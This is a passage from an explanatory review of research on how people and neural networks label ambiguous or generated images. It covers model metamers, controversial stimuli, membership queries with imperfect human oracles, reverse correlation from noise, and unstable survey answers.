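Researchers can also look for images on which people and networks are most likely to disagree. A neural network processes a picture in stages, and each stage turns the previous one's output into new numbers. Two different pictures that produce nearly the same numbers at some stage are called model metamers. From that stage on, the network processes them almost identically, so it gives them the same category.

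In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) adjusted random noise until it produced the same activations as a photograph at a chosen stage of a neural network. If the network had learned to ignore the same details as people, people should still have recognised the photographed object in the resulting image. Around 20 participants in each experiment chose among 16 categories, so chance accuracy was again 6.25%.

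Metamers from early stages tend to look like the original photograph, because the network has not yet discarded much. For metamers from late stages, human recognition fell to near chance in all ten of the standard networks tested first, although the networks recognised them as well as the photographs. The researchers found no reliable pattern in the wrong categories people chose. An annotator who judges the wrong thing, such as tone instead of accuracy, should leave a pattern, but these answers look like noise, and collecting more of them would not help.

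The same thing happened with sound. Participants listened to metamers of recorded speech and tried to identify the middle word from 793 choices. They often failed on metamers from late stages, which sounded like noise.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, in line with Gaziv and colleagues' results, but those from the models' late stages were still not fully recognisable. Feather and colleagues add that asking people to choose among 16 categories inflates the scores, because people can beat chance on severely distorted images.

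They also found that other networks' ability to recognise a network's metamers was a good predictor of people's ability to do so. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network. Agreement between several networks may still be a poor way to choose which generated images to send to people for labelling, because people often preferred a look-alike label even for the fooling images on which nearly all of Dujmović and colleagues' networks agreed. *MAME* describes a more direct approach, which uses human perceptual feedback in the search for metamers.

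Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, used images on which two networks disagree. Suppose that network A should see a 7 and network B a 3. The score for an image is

c = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability that network A gives to the presence of a 7, and so on. Because the score is the smallest of the four numbers, it is high only when all four are high. If A gives 95% to a 7 and 5% to a 3, while B gives 90% to a 3 and 10% to a 7, the score is 0.9. If B agrees with A, it drops to 0.05. The researchers started from noise, adjusted the pixels to raise the score, and kept images that reached at least 0.75.

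The advantage of this design is that nobody needs to know the correct label while making the image. Whatever people answer will count against at least one of the two networks, and against both if they see neither digit.

Thirty people judged 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. For each image, they used a five-point scale from 0% to 100% to rate how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. The ratings did not have to add up to 100%, so participants could accept two digits or reject all ten, whereas a forced choice would have made them pick one.

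Many images on which two ordinary classifiers disagreed looked meaningless to people, even when one of the classifiers had trained on varied pictures that were not digits. The network that best predicted people's ratings had learned what images of each digit look like, rather than only how to tell digits apart. This result fits Nguyen and colleagues' view that fooling images arise because a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes. In a second experiment, with small photographs, a network that combined both kinds of learning predicted ratings best.

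In both experiments, the average of the other participants' ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any network did. People therefore share some way of responding to these images that the networks had not captured, although the ordinary pictures in each set probably account for part of the agreement. Agreement also does not show that people are right, and it is hard to say what a correct rating would be for an image that two networks generated from noise.

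### Whose answer defines the truth?

Most experiments with altered photographs treat the original label as correct. Gaziv and colleagues, for example, count an answer as an error if it differs from the category of the starting photograph, even when nine out of ten answers differ from it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied alterations that change what people see without changing the network's answer, so this rule gives the wrong result.

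Their definition relies on an oracle that labels every image with its true category or, if the image cannot be labelled, a "garbage class". An alteration counts if it changes the oracle's label from one category to another while the network's label stays the same, so just making an image unreadable does not count.

To make such images, the researchers took a handwritten digit, such as an 8, and searched the training images for the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations. They then copied over as few of the differing pixels as they could. A typical successful alteration changed about 25 of the image's 784 pixels. In other versions, they could change every pixel, but only up to a limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand.

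The researchers used labels from forty people in place of an oracle that would give each image's true label. They counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the participants gave the altered image the same new label. All the participants agreed on the labels for 98 of 100 unaltered digit images.

| Alteration | Images for which people's label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels, any amount | 55% |
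| All pixels, up to 30% of the full range | 21% |
| All pixels, up to 40% of the full range | 37% |
| All pixels, up to 40%, altered by hand | 88% |

Networks with defences against ordinary adversarial examples did worse on these images than a network with none. When the few-pixel alterations changed the label people gave, the undefended network also gave the new label 80% of the time, while three defended networks did so 38% to 58% of the time. The defences make a network less sensitive to small alterations, including those that change people's labels.

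One of the networks had a mathematical proof that it would classify at least 87% of test digits correctly, however anyone altered them within the 40% limit. It gave the original label to 96 of 100 automatically altered images, as expected from the proof. But it agreed with people on only about 60% of those images, and on only 12% of the images altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it was a mistake to assume that the original labels would still be true of the altered images.

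An ideal measure of the size of an alteration would always place images of the same category closer together than images of different categories. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the labelling task itself, because anyone who had one could keep a single labelled example of each category and give every new image the label of the nearest example. Deciding which alterations preserve a label therefore requires either a system that has already learned the concept or a person who looks at the altered image.

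Elsayed and colleagues argue against letting human answers define the truth. They point out that if an adversarial example were defined as an input on which a system departs from human judgment, nobody could make one that fools people. Whether a number is prime, for example, does not depend on people's quick answers. But they concede that it is hard to say what the real category is when an image is not a picture of a real object. They therefore use the label of the original photograph and defend this by appealing to what a person with unlimited time would see, which is still a human judgment.

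The correct label for an altered image depends on the question it is meant to answer. If a photograph of a dog has been altered until most people call it a fish, "dog" is the right answer to "which animal was in front of the camera?", but "fish" may be the right answer to "what does this picture look like?". A wildlife survey needs the label "dog", while an image search engine may need "fish". Labellers who are only asked to name the best category cannot know which question the developer wants answered.

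Handwritten digits make the choice easier because people use digits to communicate, so a shape that nearly everyone reads as a 5 works as a 5. This argument is weaker when fewer people agree. Tramèr and colleagues scored the networks using the most common human answer as the true label, so an image that divided people could get the same kind of label as one everyone agreed on. Their definition includes a garbage class for images that cannot be labelled, but labelling by the most common digit never assigns an image to that class.

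## What happens when a learning algorithm invents its own questions?

Researchers made the strange images described so far in order to study people or networks. A learning algorithm can also make such images for its own training. In a membership query, the learner builds an input and the oracle labels it as falling under the concept or not.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) illustrates the idea with poker. The concept is the set of pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. The learner can make up any two hands and ask whether the first wins. Anyone who knows the rules can answer, however unlikely the hands would be in a real game.

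Angluin also considered medicine, where the oracle would be an expert. It seemed reasonable to ask an expert to classify cases that a program had composed, but it might be hard for the program to produce a simulated X-ray with exactly the features the question required. Angluin suggested that questions about general descriptions might be more reliable there.

### Why ask near the boundary?

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the concept covers every number at or above an unknown threshold. By asking about 0.5, the learner finds out which half contains the threshold. It then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. After k correct answers, the interval that contains the threshold has a length of 2⁻ᵏ, so narrowing it to a length of ε takes

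k = log₂(1/ε)

answers, rounded up. Ten answers locate the threshold to within a thousandth, and 20 to within a millionth. A learner that gets labels for random inputs needs about 1/ε of them, so 20 well-chosen labels can replace a million, as Dasgupta points out in *Two faces of active learning*.

Bisection works so well because the learner cannot predict the answer to its next question. If both answers are equally likely, a correct answer gives a full bit of information. Far from the boundary, the learner can already predict the answer, so asking provides little information.

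Dasgupta's learner asks for only 20 labels, but it still needs a million unlabelled inputs to choose its questions from. Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a proof that inventing queries cannot reduce the number of random examples a learner needs in the standard theoretical setting, where it does not know how common different inputs are.

This kind of search is also slow for some concepts. If the concept covers just one string of ten 0s and 1s, each "no" rules out only one candidate, and Angluin shows that the learner may need 1,023 questions.

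Boundary questions can slow a learner down even when every answer is correct. In *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning*, Chari and Pattanaik (2026) tested a program that had to discover a rule about the numbers from 0 to 100. A language model proposed candidate rules, and the program discarded those that contradicted an answer. To find "multiples of 4", the program needed seven questions when it chose the most informative ones, but only two when it chose at random. The informative questions eliminated most of the candidates, and the language model often failed to propose good replacements. The program learned all four of the easy rules faster with random questions, but it learned some harder rules, such as "multiples of 3 or 7", faster with informative ones.

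### What one wrong answer does

Suppose the threshold is 0.4. The learner asks about 0.5, and the person says "yes". It asks about 0.25, and the person says "no". It then asks about 0.375. The correct answer is "no", but the person says "yes", so the learner now searches between 0.25 and 0.375. The correct answer to every later question is "no", so the search closes in on 0.375. The learner never leaves this interval, so later answers cannot correct the mistake.

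The final error of 0.025 is the distance between the threshold and the question the person got wrong. A single mistake near the threshold therefore adds little error to the estimate, but it makes all the later answers useless. The learner could treat a long run of "no" as a sign of a mistake, since ten identical answers in a row would be unlikely for a threshold in a random position. It could then repeat its earlier questions, but this would help only if the person answered differently the second time.

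People are also likely to make more than one mistake near a boundary. Suppose they always answer correctly unless a number is within 0.05 of the threshold, where they answer at random. In the example above, the third question falls inside this zone, and every answer after that is random until the search leaves it. Bisection can therefore locate the threshold only to within about 0.1. That takes three or four answers, compared with about ten random examples. The advantage of 20 labels over a million exists only if the oracle is reliable to within a millionth of the boundary.

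An easier question can then give the learner more information. If the learner considers both answers equally likely but the person is right only 60% of the time, the person's answer gives about 0.03 bits. If the learner is already 90% sure of the answer and the person definitely knows it, the person's answer gives 0.47 bits, about 16 times as much.

Dasgupta describes a similar limit when even the best available classifier disagrees with some of the labels. If it disagrees with 10% of them and the learner must get very close to its performance, choosing the questions reduces the number of labels needed by roughly a factor of ten. With perfect labels, the saving grows without limit as the required precision increases.

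### Lang and Baum's experiment with digits

In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang extended bisection to inputs with many dimensions. An image with n pixels can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space, and each unit in the simple networks they studied divides this space with a flat surface called a hyperplane. Their algorithm takes one input from each category and bisects the line between them until it finds a point on the boundary. It then finds n − 1 more boundary points nearby and calculates the hyperplane's position from all n points.

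When a computer program acted as the oracle, the method reached 99% accuracy on two large artificial problems in an hour and a half. Ordinary training was still stuck at about 90% on the training data after 150 hours.

In one test, Baum and Lang had to extend the concept of parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. Bisecting the line between two such strings produces fractions, for which parity has no standard definition. They therefore chose a formula that agrees with ordinary parity on 0s and 1s but also gives an answer for fractions. No one had a similar formula for "is a 5", so a person asked about a blend of two digits would have to decide for themselves how to extend the concept.

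Baum nevertheless expected human experts to be able to answer such queries for most problems of interest, according to the abstract of *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991). Lang and Baum tested this in 1992 with the failed digit reader that Angluin and colleagues describe, in which people labeled blurs inconsistently.

*Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) quotes Lang and Baum's own description, which is somewhat different. They expected people to make mistakes if the program showed them one image after another and asked for labels. Instead, they let each person move through the possible images with a mouse and click on one that seemed "right at the edge of recognizability". People therefore chose the position of the boundary themselves, which is harder than naming a single image.

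The researchers compared the resulting classifier with five others. Three used ordinary learning methods and additional labelled digits, and all three did better. The fourth put the boundary halfway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line connecting them. It also did significantly better, without any further answers from people. The fifth, which put a randomly tilted boundary through the same midpoint, was the only one that did worse. People's clicks apparently contained some information about the boundary, but using them gave worse results than the fourth method.

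The geometry may have made people's errors worse. If two boundary points are ten units apart and someone misplaces one by five units, the line through them tilts by about 27 degrees. Baum and Lang's original algorithm would also need many answers, even for small images. To place one hyperplane among images of 28 × 28 pixels, the size of the MNIST digits, it would need 784 boundary points, one per dimension, or nearly 8,000 answers at ten per point.

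Lang and Baum suggested that finding the boundary was beyond people's ability. Bary reports that many researchers took the experiment as evidence that membership queries are not useful in practice. Bary disagrees, because the task was unintuitive and other kinds of question might suit people better, and because the algorithm did not use additional ordinary examples, which it could have combined with queries. Both objections are fair. The experiment shows that people were bad at locating a boundary precisely, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could usefully label individual invented images.

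Invented questions can work well when the answer does not come from a person. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that designed its own experiments on yeast. It chose a mutant strain and a mixture of nutrients, and a laboratory robot tested whether the strain grew. This test has an answer even if nobody has tried the mixture before, because the strain either grows or does not. Choosing experiments this way reduced the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with random experiments, and threefold compared with always running the cheapest one.

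### Learning from "I don't know" and from wrong answers

Angluin and colleagues responded to the failure with digits by developing a theory of imperfect oracles. In their first model, the oracle answers a limited membership query either correctly or with "I don't know". In the second, the oracle answers a malicious membership query with "yes" or "no", and the answer may be wrong. The oracle need not intend any harm; the query is called "malicious" because the theory allows for the worst case, in which an adversary chooses which inputs get wrong answers.

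An "I don't know" is easier to deal with than a wrong answer because the learner can tell that the answer is missing. Any method that tolerates wrong answers also tolerates omissions, since the learner can replace each "I don't know" with a guess. Angluin and colleagues left open whether the reverse is true, but they found a class of concepts for which wrong answers can require far more questions than omissions do.

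In both models, the answers are persistent, meaning the same question always gets the same answer. If mistakes were random and independent, the learner could repeat a question and take the majority answer. With persistent mistakes, such as a person's habit of reading a certain blur as a 7, the learner has to compare answers to different but related questions. For example, suppose it knows that adding a feature can never remove an input from the concept. If the oracle answers "yes" for an input with features A and B but "no" for one with A, B and C, at least one answer must be wrong.

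In the simpler version of the model with omissions, the final classifier may give the "I don't know" inputs any label. Angluin and colleagues reason that if a person cannot classify a blur between a 5 and a 7, it does not matter how the classifier labels it. This is sensible if nobody will give the classifier such a blur. If someone might, as with fooling images, a classifier trained this way could confidently label it a 5 and still count as correct.

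Angluin and colleagues also discuss an alternative model by Frazier and others, learning from a "consistently ignorant teacher". The learner must reproduce the teacher's "I don't know" answers too, so it learns three categories instead of two. The teacher may not say "I don't know" when its other answers imply the label. This model suits strange inputs better, because the learner has to learn which inputs the teacher can't label.

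Two assumptions make the theory hard to apply to images. First, the time the learner may take grows with the number and length of the inputs that get bad answers. This is workable if only a few isolated inputs get bad answers, but a blurry image has a huge number of variants. Setting each of 25 pixels to black or white gives more than 33 million images, and a person who cannot label one of them probably cannot label many of the others.

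Many of the results rely on equivalence queries, in which the learner presents a complete classifier and the oracle either approves it or supplies an input it misclassifies. Angluin warned in 1988 that an expert might not be able to answer these queries correctly. The learner can instead test its classifier on random labelled examples, but someone still has to label them correctly.

### People who make up their minds later

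People who cannot answer at first sometimes decide on an answer later. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, gives the example of someone sorting web pages into "basketball" and "other" who hesitates over a page selling basketball jerseys. After seeing several similar pages, they decide how to treat all of them. Huang and colleagues call this an epiphany, and cite an earlier study by Kulesza and others in which people sorting documents did the same.

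In their model, the oracle answers "I don't know" to every question from an unfamiliar region, such as pages about jerseys. Each new question from that region has a probability β of causing an epiphany, after which the oracle can label the whole region. The average wait is therefore 1/β questions. For a single unfamiliar region and a concept that the learner can represent perfectly, the researchers prove that the total number of questions is at most

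M + M′ + (3/β) ln(4/δ)

Here M is a bound on the number of questions needed with an oracle that knows everything, M′ is a similar bound for the part the person already understands, and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. If δ is 5%, the last term is about 131 questions when β is 10% and about 1,315 when β is 1%.

The actual number of extra questions depends on where the unfamiliar region is. In one simulation, the learner had to find a threshold at 0.5 with an error of at most 5%. When the region ran from 0.4 to 0.6, the number of extra questions grew almost in proportion to 1/β. When it ran from 0.7 to 0.9, β made almost no difference, because the learner could soon work out the labels there without asking.

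A simulation with handwritten digits gave a similar result. The learner had to separate 5s from all other digits, and the simulated oracle initially could not label either the 3s or the 1s. A 3 is easily confused with a 5. When the 3s were unfamiliar and epiphanies were rare, choosing the questions saved no labels compared with asking about random digits. When the 1s were unfamiliar, choosing the questions always saved many labels. Choosing questions therefore helps least when a person cannot label inputs near the boundary, which are the ones the learner is most likely to ask about.

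The model's treatment of epiphanies is optimistic. In the proof for the simple case, the oracle's labels after an epiphany match a correct answer that already existed. But someone who decides that jerseys count as basketball may be settling what the category means, and another person could reasonably decide the opposite. Their labels would then be consistent but not more correct. The model also assumes that epiphanies are permanent and that people say when they do not know, which a forced choice does not let them do.

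### Ambiguous digits that people can still read

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) returned to digits on the boundary between categories in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They wanted to predict how people would disagree about such digits, whereas Lang and Baum had wanted a classifier that could read digits.

They generated images in two ways. The first made images that pushed a single network to split its prediction between two digits, such as 3 and 7. The second made images that pushed one network towards predicting a 3 and another towards predicting a 7, much like the controversial images of Golan and colleagues.

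To keep the images digit-like, the researchers used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. They had trained it on MNIST, so each step made the image more like a handwritten digit, while a second adjustment moved it towards the networks' boundary. Earlier methods without a diffusion model often produced images that people could not recognise, and people's answers to them were nearly random.

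The researchers also checked whether people saw the images as digits. In a preliminary experiment, 400 people looked at generated images and answered the question "Is this image a digit?" After excluding inattentive participants, the researchers trained a network to predict the share of people who would say yes. They used its predictions to guide the generation of new images and discarded any with a predicted share below 0.5. The main experiment therefore left out most of the images that people would naturally have labeled "none of these."

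In the main experiment, 400 people had to choose a digit from 0 to 9 for each image they saw. The researchers excluded 154 people who did badly on check images. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 images, which the researchers published as a dataset called variMNIST.

For nearly 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. The method was less successful at making people disagree, and they were close to unanimous on roughly half the images. The researchers counted an image as dividing people if each of the two digits got at least 10% of the answers and together they got at least 80%. Since each image had only about six answers, one dissenting answer could be enough to meet this standard. Even so, disagreement depended on the pair of digits. More than 35% of the images between 1 and 7 or between 4 and 9 divided people, compared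 with less than 3% of those between 1 and 8 or between 7 and 8.

The researchers then trained networks on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. The training improved the networks' predictions of people's answers by about 20 percentage points. For a network called VGG, the correlation between its uncertainty about an image and how much people disagreed about it rose from 0.08 to 0.74, where 1 would mean that ranking the images by either measure gives the same order.

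Further training on one person's answers improved predictions for that person by about five more points, and helped for 241 of the 246 participants. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from stable differences between people, such as a tendency to read an ambiguous shape as a 4. A team that treated this disagreement as random error and took a majority vote would lose the information about individuals.

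In this study, a prediction is accurate if it matches the answer a person gave. That is different from identifying which digit an image shows, and there may be no correct digit if nobody wrote one. The additional training barely changed most of the networks' accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits. But four of the five networks were already at least 97% accurate, so this is only weak evidence that the ambiguous images taught them nothing about real digits.

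The answers could still help a developer who wants a digit reader to recognise when people would disagree, for example so that it can pass those cases to a human. But they would not settle where the boundary between a 4 and a 9 should be.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to facial expressions in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*. They collected 22,450 answers about 1,678 generated faces from 66 people, who chose one of six emotions each time. Training on these answers improved predictions by 5 to 35 percentage points, depending on the network, and training on an individual's answers added another 1 to 3.5 points. Because nobody felt the emotion on a generated face, the answers can show only what emotion the face seems to express.

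## Can answers about pure noise reveal a concept?

The generated digits and faces in those experiments still resembled something, whereas white noise, in which every pixel takes an independent random value, depicts nothing. Even so, if someone looks for a particular object in thousands of noise images, the average of the images they say contain it can show what they were looking for. This method, called reverse correlation, provides the strongest case that answers about meaningless inputs carry information.

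### The letter S in static

In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) showed participants white noise and asked them to say when they saw a letter S. Participants were told that half the images contained one, but none did. They firmly believed they saw the letter. In a second experiment, participants believed they saw a smile on a face.

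The researchers then compared the images that got a "yes" with those that got a "no". Roop, Parrell and Lammert (2023) report in *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation* that each participant judged 20,000 images, and that an S emerged from each one's answers. Gosselin and Schyns had smoothed the result, which removes speckle but assumes that the S people had in mind contained no fine detail.

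Every "yes" was wrong, but the answers must have depended on the images. If people had pressed keys at random, the average of the "yes" images would have differed from the average of the "no" images only by chance.

Researchers still use the method. *Time^2* (2026), for example, applies it to noise that changes over time, to find out which features of an image the brain processes at each moment.

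### Why averaging works

Suppose a noise image x is a list of d numbers, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The observer has a template c, a list of d weights describing what they are looking for, scaled to a length of 1. The match between the image and the template is c·x, which means multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding up the results. In the usual model, which Roop and colleagues set out, the observer says "yes" when

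c·x + ε > 0

where ε is internal noise, such as lapses of attention.

Any image can be split into a part that lies along the template and a remainder. With this kind of noise, the remainder is independent of the match, so it has no effect on the answer. It averages out to zero among the accepted images and among the rejected ones. Only the part along the template differs between them. If the internal noise has a standard deviation of σ, the expected difference is

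E[x | yes] − E[x | no] = 2√(2/π) / √(1 + σ²) × c

The difference between the two averages therefore points along the template. Internal noise makes it smaller but does not change its direction.

Now suppose the image has 1,000 pixels and the internal noise is three times as large as the variation in the match. The probability that an answer agrees with the template is ½ + (1/π) arcsin(1/√10), or about 60%, which is worth about 0.03 bits. The expected difference has a length of about 0.50. With n answers, the sampling error in each pixel has a variance of about 4/n, so the error over the whole image has a length of about √(4d/n). It equals the signal when

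n = (π/2)(1 + σ²)d

which is about 16,000 answers. At that point, the estimated template has a correlation of about 0.71 with the real one. A tenth as many answers would give a correlation of 0.30, and four times as many would give 0.90.

The number of answers needed grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so an image of 100 × 100 pixels would need about 157,000. Fewer are needed if the template is concentrated in a small area. If it used only 25 of the 1,000 pixels, with equal weights, the estimate for each of those pixels would be about six standard errors from zero after 16,000 answers. Roop and colleagues also assume a simple template, one that a few basic patterns can describe, and they obtained better reconstructions from fewer simulated answers. Even so, Duwell and Greenberg (2026) note in *Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments* that researchers often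 need 5,000 to 10,000 trials to get an interpretable image.

A general tendency to say "no" does little harm. It moves the threshold away from zero, but the difference between the averages still points along the template. Someone who accepts only a third of the images would need about 7% more answers for the same precision.

The type of noise matters more. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, point out that the average is an unbiased estimate only if the inputs are spread symmetrically in every direction. *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* shows that the method can fail for neurons with a threshold when the inputs are natural scenes. Fooling images and the boundary images that a learning algorithm constructs are not spread symmetrically either, because a program has selected them. An average of the ones people accepted could reflect how the program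 selected the images as well as how people judged them.

The derivation also assumes that each person uses a single template. Someone who accepted both a light S on a dark background and a dark S on a light one would answer systematically, but the two patterns would cancel out in the average.

### Faces that could be anywhere

*Faces in the mist* (Rieth, Lee and colleagues, 2011) found a similar problem when people looked for any face instead of one particular shape. In three experiments with 699 students in total, the researchers first showed real faces or letters mixed with noise, made them harder to see, and then switched to pure noise without telling the students. Each student judged the same 480 images of random dark blobs, and the researchers encouraged students to say "yes" about half the time. The students said "yes" to about a third of the images, and the vast majority later said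 they were convinced that some had contained a target.

Answers about letters depended on dark patches near the centre of the image, while answers about faces depended on dark patches scattered across it. The patches for faces had no obvious structure, but their relationship to the answers was stronger than random answers would produce. When the researchers added a face-sized oval to every image, a rough pattern of eyes, nose and mouth emerged. They suggest that people had been seeing faces in different places, so averaging blurred the faces together. An average with no obvious structure therefore does not show that the answers were random.

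The researchers left almost a quarter of the participants in the first face experiment out of the analysis, including anyone who reported fewer than five faces. None of the images contained a face, so the people who reported fewer than five had labelled them most accurately. Excluding them still makes sense in a study of illusions, since people who never say "yes" provide no accepted images to average.

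### From noise to a working classifier

A template might look like a car to researchers and still be useless for recognising cars. In *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014), Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues used real photographs to test templates derived from noise.

Random pixels almost never resemble an object, so the researchers sampled noise in feature spaces, where the numbers represent properties such as shapes and colours. One of these spaces came from a late stage of a network trained on ImageNet. A program converted each of 150,000 random points into an image, and online workers said whether they saw a particular object in it. The workers earned ten cents per 100 images, so labelling every image once would cost $150. The researchers occasionally included an easy example with a known answer, kept only the work of people who did well on these, and left these examples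 out of the template.

The template was the average of the accepted points minus the average of the rejected ones. The researchers used it as a classifier by scoring each photograph on how well its features matched the template. The table gives the average precision, which is higher when photographs of the object rank nearer the top. For comparison, the table also includes classifiers trained on one or five photographs of the object and many photographs without it.

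| Object | Chance | Template from noise | One photograph | Five photographs | Five photographs and template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 7.3 | 27.5 | 11.6 | 37.8 | 43.5 |
| Person | 32.3 | 65.6 | 55.2 | 70.1 | 73.7 |
| Fire hydrant | 0.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Bottle | 4.5 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 38.1 | 38.7 |
| Television | 2.6 | 23.8 | 38.6 | 66.7 | 68.8 |

The templates beat chance for all five objects, though only slightly for bottles. For cars, people and fire hydrants, they also beat a classifier trained on one photograph, even though no worker had labelled a picture of the object for the template. But a classifier trained on five photographs beat the template for every object, and did far better for fire hydrants. Vondrick and colleagues do not expect the method to replace large labelled datasets, but suggest using it when there are no examples, such as for something a person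 has imagined but never seen.

The bottle template favoured blue objects, which the researchers think contributed to its poor score. A bottle template using hand-designed features that mainly describe edges scored 15.9, so the shape people imagined may have been more useful than the colour.

Some of the success is also due to the network, which had learned its features from labelled photographs. Vondrick and colleagues reply that its training had not included fire hydrants, and that the hand-designed features also gave competitive results. For fire hydrants, however, the hand-designed features scored only 0.8, compared with 5.9 for the network's.

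Borji and Lin applied the method to neural networks, whose ability to recognise the real objects is easy to measure. They gave a million noise images to a network that could read 99.2% of handwritten test digits, and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise, although the network had called most of the noise an "8". The researchers then labelled each real digit according to which average it matched best. This was right 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The network's answers about noise therefore revealed only a small part of its ability to recognise digits.

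A simpler classifier produced averages that looked nothing like digits but still labelled 47.6% of real digits correctly. How meaningful an average looks to people is therefore a poor guide to how much information it contains.

### An average always produces an image

People can also see meaning in an average that contains none. In social psychology, researchers often add noise to a photograph of a face, show people two versions, and ask which looks more trustworthy or more feminine. They then average the chosen noise and add it back to the photograph. In *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*, Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019) warn that this procedure produces an image even if every answer was random. The image will still look like a face because it is built on a photograph of one.

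The usual check is to ask other people to rate the averaged images. Brinkman and colleagues object that raters may also read something into random noise, and that their ratings depend on which other images they see.

*Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure* (Cone and colleagues, 2020) finds that this design also produces too many false positives. Two averages of random noise differ by chance, and if enough people rate the images, that difference can look statistically significant.

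Brinkman and colleagues propose measuring how far the average of a participant's chosen noise patterns is from zero, rather than relying on anyone's impression. If the participant consistently chooses similar patterns, less of the noise cancels out and the distance is larger. The researchers compare this distance with the distances for 10,000 simulated participants who choose at random.

In the 1,000-pixel example, a test of this kind would detect the signal about four times out of five after 2,000 answers, but the estimated template would have a correlation of only 0.34 with the real one. Researchers therefore need far fewer answers to show that the answers are not random than to tell what they depend on.

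Agreement about a single image is weaker evidence than it seems. *A machine learning approach to predict perceptual decisions* shows a noise image, one of 402 in the study, that six out of seven people classified as a face. In Rieth and colleagues' first experiment, the participants they kept said "face" 39% of the time. If seven people each said "face" at random at that rate, six or seven of the 402 images would get at least six "face" votes.

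*Improving reverse correlation analysis of faces*, which draws on 12 studies, notes that researchers rarely check whether averaged face images are reliable or valid.

### What the answers describe

Even a perfectly recovered template describes the person who answered. The labels that Gosselin and Schyns collected carried information about the S each observer had in mind and how closely each image resembled that S. They could carry no information about the correct answer, because it was always "no", as it is for most fooling images.

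Different people can have different templates for the same word. When Vondrick and colleagues asked workers to look for sports balls in noise, the average from workers in India was a red ball, while the average from workers in the United States was orange or brown. The researchers suggest that the Indian workers imagined cricket balls and the Americans imagined basketballs or American footballs. Both groups had a correct idea of a sports ball, but a classifier built from one group's template would favour that group's sports.

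People also differ in how readily they see things in noise. In *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness*, Salge, Pollmann and Reeder (2020) told 42 people that about half of a series of noise images would contain faces. The number of faces reported varied widely, and people with more vivid mental imagery tended to report more. The researchers then told a second group to say "yes" only if they thought they had really seen a face. The link with imagery was weaker in this group, which suggests that some of the first group's answers reflected the instructions.

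*I see moving people* (Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol, 2026) tested the effect of expectations more directly. The 74 participants watched moving dots and said whether they could see a person walking. Half the displays contained a walker made of 12 dots, and the other half contained the same dots in scrambled positions. The researchers added 24 to 192 other moving dots as noise. They told one group that 75% of the displays contained a walker and the other that 25% did.

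People who expected more walkers said "yes" more readily. The difference between the groups was 0.79 standard deviations with the least noise and 1.55 with the most, although the increase was statistically significant only at the highest level. Both groups said "no" more often as noise increased, so noise did not simply make people more likely to report walkers.

The researchers acknowledge that participants may have relied on the stated percentage when they could not see well, without any change in what they saw. This would be reasonable, because someone who sees nothing in a display but believes that 75% of displays contain a walker will be right most often by always saying "yes". The effect also disappeared among the 26 participants who had guessed the study's purpose by the halfway point.

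Expectations affect labelling in a similar way whether they change what people see or only what they answer. In reverse correlation, an expectation mostly moves the threshold for saying "yes", so the template can still be recovered, but in ordinary labelling the shifted answers are used directly as labels. If a developer tells labellers that three quarters of the images contain a walker, the labels on the noisiest images may mostly reflect that figure.

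## What do people answer when they have no opinion?

Survey researchers have found that many people who understand the words of a question but have no opinion about its subject answer anyway. Their difficulty differs from that of people looking for a face in noise, who at least know what a face is.

### Answers that change between interviews

The political scientist Philip Converse analysed a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he found that on some issues a person's earlier answer barely helped to predict the later one. He concluded that many of the answers were non-attitudes, which people had chosen as if at random, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

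Suppose that 20% of people have a fixed opinion on a yes/no question and the other 80% flip a fair coin in each interview. About 60% will give the same answer twice, because the 20% with opinions always will and half of the rest will by chance. This share will be the same whether the interviews are two years apart or four. If people were gradually changing their minds, agreement would fall as the gap grew. Converse found that answers to one question, about leaving housing and electric power to private business, closely fitted the coin-flipping pattern.

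But a different population would produce the same figures. If everyone leans one way and gives their favoured answer 72% of the time, 60% will again answer the same way twice. In both populations, 40% will give the same answer three times in a row. The two differ only slightly at a fourth interview, when 30% of the first population and 28% of the second will have given the same answer every time. Repeating a question can therefore show that answers are unstable without showing whether most people have no opinion or everyone has a weak one. A developer would want to know which, because averaging many answers can recover a weak opinion but doesn't help when people have none.

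### Opinions about laws that do not exist

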